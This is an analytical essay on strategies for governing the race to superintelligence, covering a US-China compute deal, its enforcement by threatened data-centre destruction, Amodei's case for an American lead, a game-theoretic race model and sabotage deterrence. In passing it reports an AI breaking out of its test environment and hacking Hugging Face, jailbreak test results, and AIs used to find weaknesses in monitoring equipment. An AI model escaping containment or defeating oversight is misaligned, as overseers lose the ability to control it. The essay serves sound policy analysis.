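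Over a longer period, cheaper training would make the inspections ineffective, just as it would under a halt. Alexander adds that delay has its own risks, because advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He thinks this is a reason to limit any delay to decades.

### More chips make a breakdown more dangerous

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, supports the idea of a slowdown but argues that this version could make the deal's collapse much more dangerous. The world would keep adding chips while the deal lasted, and anyone who broke it could use them all at once. He compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden buildings.

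In the paper's figures, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year for three years from 2030, reaching roughly 100 times its 2030 level by 2033. Slower growth multiplies it by about 100 again by 2040, bringing it to roughly 10,000 times its 2030 level. The paper also estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033, after two tenfold rises (5 × 5), and about 600 times faster in 2040, after four (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

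The result depends heavily on the multiplier. Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, guesses that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an explosion sixfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. The table shows Davidson's calculation redone with those numbers.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | Time for a one-year explosion, 2033 | Time for a one-year explosion, 2040 |
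|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | About 30 days | About 2.4 days |
| 5 times (Davidson's figure) | About 15 days | About 14 hours |
| 6 times | About 10 days | About 7 hours |
| 8 times | About 6 days | About 2 hours |

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and the same multiplier might not hold for four tenfold steps in a row. Some experiments might take days no matter how many chips were available. The figures for 2040 are therefore much less certain than those for 2033. But even a month would leave two governments very little time to notice what was happening, agree on what it meant and stop it.

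Software would add to the danger. Companies would publish their discoveries before regulators banned the riskiest ones, so a country that broke the deal would already have the instructions for everything on the banned list. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try building superintelligence. Davidson expects this to make the deal less stable, because a government that feared a rival might reach superintelligence within a week would be tempted to move first.

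How bad a collapse would be depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an unrestrained race were 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster explosion after the collapse could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, a failed Plan A could cause the disaster it was designed to prevent.

### The threat to destroy the data centres

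Plan A acknowledges this problem and proposes a safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. The idea is close to the sabotage deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, except that in Plan A the two countries would make themselves vulnerable on purpose.

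Davidson doubts that the two countries could detect a violation in time. A government might tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in it. If inspectors took several days to notice, the intelligence explosion might be over, or the violator might have copied its new models and discoveries to safety before losing its data centres. He suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to help look for such weaknesses, though he notes that inspectors need the same kind of research to improve their equipment.

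Work on a simpler problem shows how precise the checks would have to be. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) examines how outsiders could verify the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That might be enough to confirm that companies are slowing down today. If the same error applied to all the compute in Plan A's world in 2033, it would equal six times the compute that existed in 2030.

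Punishment would also have to be fast. A country planning to cheat could disable the shut-off mechanism in its chips beforehand and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres, but the arrangement becomes harder to manage once a third power catches up. If Europe put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could stop a European project by itself. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, but China might prefer to join Europe.

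Davidson worries most about whether the victim of a violation would carry out its threat to attack the violator's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents the first attack, since the United States expects that Russia would respond to a nuclear launch with its own. Under Plan A, the violation is a secret AI project, and the first attack is the punishment for it. If the United States cheated and China bombed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. Fear of retaliation would therefore discourage China from enforcing the deal, and the United States could count on that.

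Even a strike would not let China catch up with the United States. Under the plan, each country may keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's working compute to China's 20%, but 80% of the stored chips to China's 8%. If both countries lost everything except their stored chips, China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth. The United States might also have copied its new models elsewhere before the attack.

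Destroying the violator's data centres would not be enough either, because it could quickly build new ones. The other side would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. NVIDIA has already lobbied successfully against American controls on its exports, and the pressure against bombing would be far greater. A leader convinced that an intelligence explosion would kill everyone might still order the attack, but the deal would need every leader of both countries to be that sure for a decade.

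Davidson suggests that highly reliable AIs could order the attack without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, and people would have to trust AIs with that power before researchers had finished learning how to make them trustworthy.

False alarms are a serious concern because there may be no clear sign that a violation has begun. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post, notes that radar can detect a missile launch and that each nuclear power knows the others can see it, while evidence of an intelligence explosion would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts who often disagree. The post adds that a country might use the threat for other purposes. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips, and American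 leaders would have to consider that before signing.

### Limiting chips instead of software

Davidson suggests reversing the plan, so that governments would ban new chip factories and add no more compute, but let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement then broke down, the result would be less explosive, because there would be fewer chips to seize and redirect.

One drawback is that the AI itself might be harder to supervise, because developers would have to get more out of the same chips, and neuralese is a likely way to do that. Davidson replies that researchers will need to learn how to align such systems eventually, and could start with help from today's more readable ones. Better software could also leak to secret projects. Stronger security would help, as would favouring algorithms that work only at very large scale or run well only on the special chips in approved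 data centres.

Davidson does not know which approach is safer. He would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If neuralese proved too dangerous, governments could allow more chips and adopt Plan A's approach, although making the chips would take time. If Plan A came first and inspections proved too slow, governments would have to destroy extremely valuable factories and data centres, which they would be very reluctant to do.

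This argument is partly persuasive, since refusing permission for a data centre is much easier than demolishing one that millions of people use. But software progress is also hard to reverse, because governments cannot make researchers forget an algorithm the way they can destroy a chip factory, and a few years of that progress would make every existing chip more dangerous. So the software-first path is easier to leave only if security is good enough to keep the new algorithms inside approved projects.

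Hidden chips would also matter more. In the launch discussion, one reader proposed going further and dismantling the world's chip industry, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. An *AI 2040* author replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a much larger threat, as it would be under any halt. A freeze on chips would have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

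The same reader made a practical case for controlling chips. He imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new training method. The American regulator, which has 200 staff and a long list of other complaints, takes months to notice the problem. By then European and American companies have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over AI that seems only a little smoother to use. The reader doubted that governments could slow progress in algorithms more than twofold in this way, but thought they could control factories and machines.

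Larsen, who worked on Plan A, says that limiting compute would address Davidson's objection and be easier to enforce than the published plan. Another member of the team counted a version that limits compute among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

### Why would either country sign?

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Plan A would roughly halve the American share by 2040 and double China's, and publishing algorithms would remove most of America's lead in software as well.

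Davidson thinks this could be very harmful if the deal collapsed into an open race. China might then win because of its greater industrial strength, and he expects a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. If the two sides destroyed each other's data centres, China would lose most of its new compute but keep what it had learned about algorithms and chips. Davidson still thinks the plan reduces the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese domination. He would like versions that change the current balance less.

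A reader of the launch discussion complained that the United States would give up its lead. An author replied that by 2040 lie detectors and better inspections would make everyone confident that no secret projects existed. The reply answers the worry about hidden projects, but not Davidson's worry about an open race that begins in, say, 2034.

The appeal of a deal for China is that an enforced tie is better than losing. Krier complained that Plan A gives Beijing no convincing reason to accept. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that China's present position is terrible and that its leaders will realise this as AI improves. That reply assumes that the United States will stay ahead and that Beijing will see the danger in time. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions both assumptions. It puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation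 and industrial robots, among much else. If China sees itself as a rising power and does not expect to lose, it might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

Daniel Kokotajlo's team conceded that a smaller gap would weaken China's reasons to sign but said it would strengthen America's. AI Futures Project members expect the side that is falling behind to want a deal more than the leader does. So a deal may be easiest to reach when neither side is sure of winning, or when both fear losing control of their AI more than they fear each other. Leaders' own interests also matter. One reader noted that Plan A might make ordinary Chinese citizens richer while weakening the leaders who would have to approve it. An author replied that those leaders would be in much greater danger if the United States reached superintelligence first.

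There may not be much time to persuade them. In the story, the deal is in place by 2029, and in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts for advanced AI had moved slightly earlier.

### What happens when they disagree?

Even after signing, the two governments would repeatedly have to decide which research was too dangerous. In the scenario's example from 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. The method would be worth a great deal of money, but it would also undermine safety tests, which examine a model before release and depend on it not gaining new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United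 States adopts one too.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries rely on a phone call like this when they have no agreement. Treaties usually narrow disputes by setting out how to resolve them, as the World Trade Organization does for trade. Plan A describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's data centres, but barely describes how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. The post suggests that this gap exists because any voting rule that favoured one country would be unacceptable to the other, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. It also questions why the scenario's international body keeps making wise choices when its members decide by bargaining power.

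Kokotajlo's team replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. They argued that research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if countries had to handle each dispute as it arose. Krier had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the plan was central planning by a small elite and left too little room for trial and error. The team answered that private companies would try many approaches to alignment while regulators banned only the most dangerous research, based on evidence that anyone could inspect. They said this would give the world ten years to make and correct mistakes, compared with a few months at most under the other plans.

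The two governments might settle some disputes by leaving the ceiling where it was until both agreed to raise it. A failed negotiation would then only cause delay. But they would still have to agree on what counted as raising the ceiling, and the Chinese company in the 2031 example could argue that its method only made existing AI more useful.

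## Would it be safer for one side to get there first?

A joint slowdown requires both the United States and China to be willing, and so far they have agreed only to talk. A government that expects someone to build superintelligence regardless may decide that it should get there first, which is the reasoning behind a national race. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal for an American project is well known, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made some of the fullest recent arguments for an American lead. Amodei also wants AI to develop more slowly, so he argues for staying ahead rather than going as fast as possible.

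### The case for a careful leader

In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips to build and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and its huge industrial base to military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might make their lead permanent by using it to build even better AI.

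A lead in AI could matter far more than a lead in most technologies. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses", which could put 10 million to work on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. A country whose AI was three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Dictators could also use AI to stay in power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, work that AI could do instead.

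An even race would also be bad for safety. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. Anthropic expects companies in such a race to release products without enough testing, and governments to avoid rules that might slow their own side. It wants democracies to establish a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would also give them more influence in safety talks with China.

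This argument depends on American developers being more careful, and Anthropic offers some evidence that they are. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety tests. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is useful evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about loss of control, and it was an American AI that broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

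That incident helped change Amodei's mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents that was more capable but just as badly aligned might be able to take over the entire internet. He was also alarmed by how much AI was speeding up its own development. He called for a slowdown, but argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses this limit.

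In his latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argues that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can make it safe. But he also wants American laws to limit the pace. Taurel reports in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026) that Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and wants Congress to impose a similar slowdown on its competitors. Some critics oppose even a limited slowdown, as the title of Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) shows.

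### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of using a lead to improve safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

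A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, the teams are almost equally able, so one can win by being slightly more reckless. As μ grows, differences in ability matter more and neglecting safety helps less.

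Suppose there are two teams, with e and μ both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth about 0.8 to this team and losing is worth nothing, so the extra percentage point raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains from the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one.

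The cuts stop when both teams reach 0.5, because the gain from another cut has fallen to 0.005, the same as the loss from the added risk. Each team still wins half the time, so neither gained an advantage by giving up caution, but the chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%. Each team's expected payoff is now 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken complete precautions.

When there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, each team chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if the result is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas to four situations.

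| Situation | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer in this model. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk of disaster is 0.5% with five teams and 1.3% with two. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

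Knowledge is dangerous because teams use it to decide when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak will cut its precautions to have a chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut them to stay in front. The table's middle and right-hand columns show that knowing about rivals can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only about oneself, depending on enmity and on how much ability matters. When the model appeared in 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers effectively didn't know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now compare benchmark scores within days of a release. Keeping progress secret might reduce the pressure, but it would also make it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach an agreement.

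The case where everyone knows everything fits Amodei's argument best. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3, because the second team would have to abandon all precautions to catch up. If e is only 0.5, the same lead lets it choose 0.6. A larger lead can therefore make the leader safer in this model, but enmity reduces the benefit, and a policy that increased both by half would leave the leader no safer.

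These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one round and assumes every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, dislikes all its rivals equally, and cannot steal from them, attack them or make a deal. It also assumes a slow enough team can make AI completely safe, which is why some entries in the table are zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would reject that assumption for anything like today's methods. The model also treats all the teams as equally good winners, so it cannot show whether a democratic winner would be worth the extra danger of a race.

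### How big is the lead?

By most estimates, the United States leads China by less than a year. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the political analyst Dan Wang puts the gap between the leading laboratories at six to nine months as of November 2026, and says the United States has roughly seven times as much compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes a gap of several months or more. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares publicly available models using benchmark scores from 3 December, and finds that the best Chinese model that anyone can download, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best American models.

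These measurements could understate the lead, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. The measurements could also understate how much the lead depends on secrecy. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of collecting the outputs of American models on a large scale and training their own models to imitate them, a method called distillation. If this is true, those laboratories may be able to copy an American advance much sooner than they could develop it themselves.

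The leading American developers are closer still to one another. On 17 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that the two models roughly tie on its benchmark index, although Fable scored 17 percentage points higher on tasks from Epoch's own work. So even if the United States had a comfortable lead over China, each company would still have a close rival at home.

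That makes it hard to use the American lead to slow down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But if democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, they have six to nine months by Wang's estimate. American companies could use those months only once, and if they used them all, they would be level with China, in the kind of race Amodei wants to avoid.

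A few months could matter much more during an intelligence explosion. In the AI Futures Project's race scenario, AI research reaches 25 times its current pace, at which six months would bring as much progress as more than twelve years at today's rate. A small lead could then become a decisive strategic advantage, but the leader would have very little time to notice that something had gone wrong with its own AI.

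### Using chips to stay ahead

The United States tries to preserve its lead mainly by limiting China's access to chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the policy to October 2022, when Washington introduced sweeping export controls to slow China down while also helping American companies push ahead. Huawei cannot yet make up the shortfall. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

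How much the controls achieve depends on how well officials enforce them. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander discussed projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington let NVIDIA sell advanced chips to China, the advantage would fall to about two to one.

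Alexander uses these numbers to argue that safety rules are a minor part of the competition. He estimates that the rules under discussion at the time would have added 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold. This is a good answer to people who oppose safety tests because of China but support selling it chips. The argument is less reassuring for a real slowdown, because delaying a model by six months shortens the lead by six months.

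He also estimates that ten times as much compute gives a country a lead of one to two years. The United States now has about seven times as much as China and leads by less than a year, at least in released models. Smuggling, distillation and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could each help explain why the lead isn't longer.

The latest American rule targets those rented chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is meant to stop those companies from using foreign data centres to get round the ban on importing chips. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites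 unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses this access entirely. If other Chinese companies suffer similar delays, the United States might get closer to the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

### Could racing bring on the dangers?

Chip controls might widen the American lead over China but also increase the hostility that makes a race dangerous. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026) reports a hostile response in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. But he also thinks the United States should be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual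 deal, so pressure and negotiation can be compatible.

A larger lead could make war more likely. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American advantage might make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects. They might also threaten to do so in advance, as supporters of sabotage deterrence would expect.

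The race can look much the same from the Chinese side. In Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu says that slowing down his own work would be pointless because other companies would carry on. He says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One engineer's blog post is no guide to Chinese policy, but Amodei makes a very similar argument about China.

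Supporters of the race can reply that American restraint would not stop China. Anthropic notes that Beijing began its big investments in chips years before the export controls. This is a fair answer to the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but the controls could still have made Chinese leaders more determined, or more afraid of what the United States would do if it won.

American companies are also racing each other, and a lead over China gives a company no extra time if a competitor at home is about to overtake it. Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning and questions whether the industry should regulate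 itself. A government could instead merge the companies into a single national project, which would end the race at home but put far more power in one place.

Amodei recognises that danger. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, but he warns that an automated drone army might obey them, allowing a government to make its power permanent. He worries that it isn't safe to leave AI entirely to either governments or companies. His proposed safeguards include putting autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislators, banning their use at home, and giving people who face legal action by the government access to AI as good as the government's. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his general view that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

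These safeguards would have to be in place before any country won the race, since a government with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore new ones. Yet Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act, while AI may take only a year or two to become powerful enough to justify his fears. So a democracy that wins quickly might have few working checks on its leaders by the time the race ends.

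All of this assumes that the winner can control its AI. If it can't, the United States has no lead to use, and it makes little difference whether the AI that escapes was built in California or Beijing. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning in his writing on safety that AI may escape human control, while assuming in his writing on China that it will obey whichever government builds it.

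Amodei can answer that both outcomes are possible and that the right methods make control more likely. How strong that answer is depends on how good the methods are. Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei dismisses some of the main arguments for expecting misaligned AI without explaining in detail why they are wrong. If alignment is likely to succeed within the months a lead provides, a careful leader has a strong case for staying ahead. If it needs decades, a nine-month lead is almost worthless. Someone who expects it to take that long should prefer a halt, even with a serious risk that China would cheat.

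### One project for everyone

Merging the competitors would also end the race. Governments would pool their researchers, chips and models in one international project and ban comparable work everywhere else. In the race model, this is the simplest solution, because a team with no rivals has nothing to gain by cutting corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. The project could wait for better alignment methods without a rival overtaking it, and its members could share the benefits.

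Members of an international project would need most of the same measures that a halt requires to keep outsiders from starting their own projects. Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt could give way to a single project, so an international project is more a way to end a halt than an alternative to one.

Governments considered something like this for nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI project would face the same argument over whether the leader should surrender its advantage before or after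 its rivals accept inspections.

If the plan succeeded, it would create a more complete monopoly than any other strategy. The people who ran the project would control the world's only superintelligence, and no competitor could restrain them. Members could reduce this risk by requiring several countries to approve every major training run and by keeping essential parts of the system in different countries. But the more countries that could block a decision, the harder it would be to act in an emergency. A country might also place loyal staff in the project, copy its models and leave, which would restart the race with much better technology.

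In a single project, one mistake could also affect all the work on alignment. Under Plan A, many companies would try different approaches to alignment, and their AIs would watch one another. An international project could have competing teams, but they would share the same managers, who would decide whose warnings to take seriously.

A joint project would also have to settle which countries could belong. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, observes that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A project run by the United States and China alone would make that arrangement official. Including more countries would make the project fairer, but would give each power less control over a technology that it might otherwise have had to itself.

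Amodei prefers a looser arrangement, a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, while each country kept authority over its own affairs. This would require much less of its members than a single project, but the coalition would still race China and try to win by denying chips to outsiders. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually will. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and suppress dissent.

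## Can threats of sabotage hold rivals back?

A country that expects to lose the race, and doesn't trust the winner, can try to disable the winner's project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of such attacks could keep every country from trying to win. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied data for training AI. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

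Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and China isn't. If the American project succeeds, China will depend on American goodwill to survive as an independent power. If the developers lose control of their AI, China is in danger along with everyone else. China therefore has a strong reason to stop the project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The United States would have the same reason if China were ahead. If both governments expect this, neither gains much by funding a project the other will wreck.

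Hendrycks and colleagues present this partly as a prediction and partly as advice. They deny that they are urging anyone to attack. They think the threat of sabotage will exist anyway, and their advice is meant to make it less likely to cause a war. Governments would say in advance what kinds of AI work would provoke sabotage and how their response would escalate. They would also put data centres far from cities and develop ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots.

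Threats of sabotage don't work on terrorists, who have no giant data centres to sabotage. The strategy therefore includes non-proliferation, which means tracking advanced chips and protecting powerful models from theft and misuse. Its remaining part, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, and making more chips at home so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply. A country that keeps up has less reason to panic about its rivals, though the same chips would also help it race if it later chose to.

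### What the threat needs

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against a checklist from the study of military deterrence. For threats of sabotage, the main requirements are these:

1. Each state can see its rival's dangerous projects.
2. Both sides know roughly which activity would provoke an attack, and nobody can reach superintelligence without it.
3. Each state is able to disable a project, and its rival believes it would.
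4. Any retaliation stays limited, since a state that expects a nuclear war in return may not dare to act.
5. There is enough time between the warning and superintelligence to make a decision and carry it out.

The threat must also outweigh whatever the rival hopes to gain, which is difficult when the prize might be permanent dominance.

### When would an attack pay?

A small example shows why good information matters so much. Suppose China thinks it would lose 100 units of value if the American project succeeded and 20 if it sabotaged the project, including the risk of retaliation. Assume for now that sabotage always works. If the project has a probability p of succeeding, China loses 100 × p on average by waiting and 20 by attacking, so it does better by attacking once p exceeds 20%.

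But China has to estimate p from outside. If the true figure is 10% and its spies report 30%, China attacks, accepts a loss of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10, and may start a needless war. If the true figure is 50% and they report 10%, China waits and faces an expected loss of 50 when it could have lost only 20 by attacking. By the time the spies correct their mistake, it may be too late to attack.

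In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how each error could happen. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and assume it was rushing to build superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had taken much less money and hardware than comparable American models.

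Uncertainty can make an attack worthwhile even if the spies report it honestly. Suppose they think p is equally likely to be 5% or 65%. The average is 35%, so China attacks, although half the time it has no need to. If inspectors could find out which figure was right, China would attack only when p was 65%. Its average loss would fall from 20 to 12.5, the average of 5 and 20. The United States would also avoid an attack whenever p was 5%, so both sides would have a reason to allow inspections.

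The 20% threshold rises if sabotage is unreliable. An attack that works half the time removes only half the danger, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 40%. One that works a fifth of the time is never worthwhile. A greater risk of retaliation also raises the threshold. If it brings the attacker's expected loss to 60, even an attack that always works is worthwhile only when p is above 60%. A country can therefore discourage sabotage by protecting its data centres or threatening to hit back hard, but if it does both well enough, the threat of sabotage no longer restrains its own project.

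Real leaders would not calculate this precisely, but their beliefs about the stakes would still matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises run by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Participants who thought the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A leader who believed this might not wait for better intelligence. Arnold adds that a country that expected an attack might attack first, and that its rival would know this.

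### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that most of them are missing or doubtful for AI.

| Question | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response? | A missile launch | Gradual progress, with no single obvious moment |
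| Can the other side see it? | Yes, in time to respond | It can see large data centres, but perhaps not hidden ones or what the AI can do |
| Is it clear who attacked? | Almost always | AI could disguise who was behind an attack |
| Could the victim still strike back? | Yes, because enough weapons would survive | Unclear, especially against a rival with far better AI |
| Would the response work? | Almost certainly | Sabotage might fail, and the owner could rebuild or move the project |
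| Could the weapon escape control? | Accidents are possible, but warheads don't act by themselves | Yes |
| Do both sides understand the rules? | Yes | Not yet |

The ability to strike back may be the most important of these. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I the loss from making the attempt itself. The strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory is greater than (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π.

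With I = 10 and D = 1,000, a strike that has a 90% chance of success is better than not striking if victory is worth more than about 122. If the enemy hides its weapons better and that chance falls to 10%, victory must be worth more than 9,100. So when both sides protect their weapons, it is safer for both to wait. But in a race to build powerful AI, the country that waits may have no way to retaliate once its rival has won. It also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI.

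Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, concludes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that sabotage deterrence reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war because neither could gain by striking first, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), both sides must always be ready to strike first.

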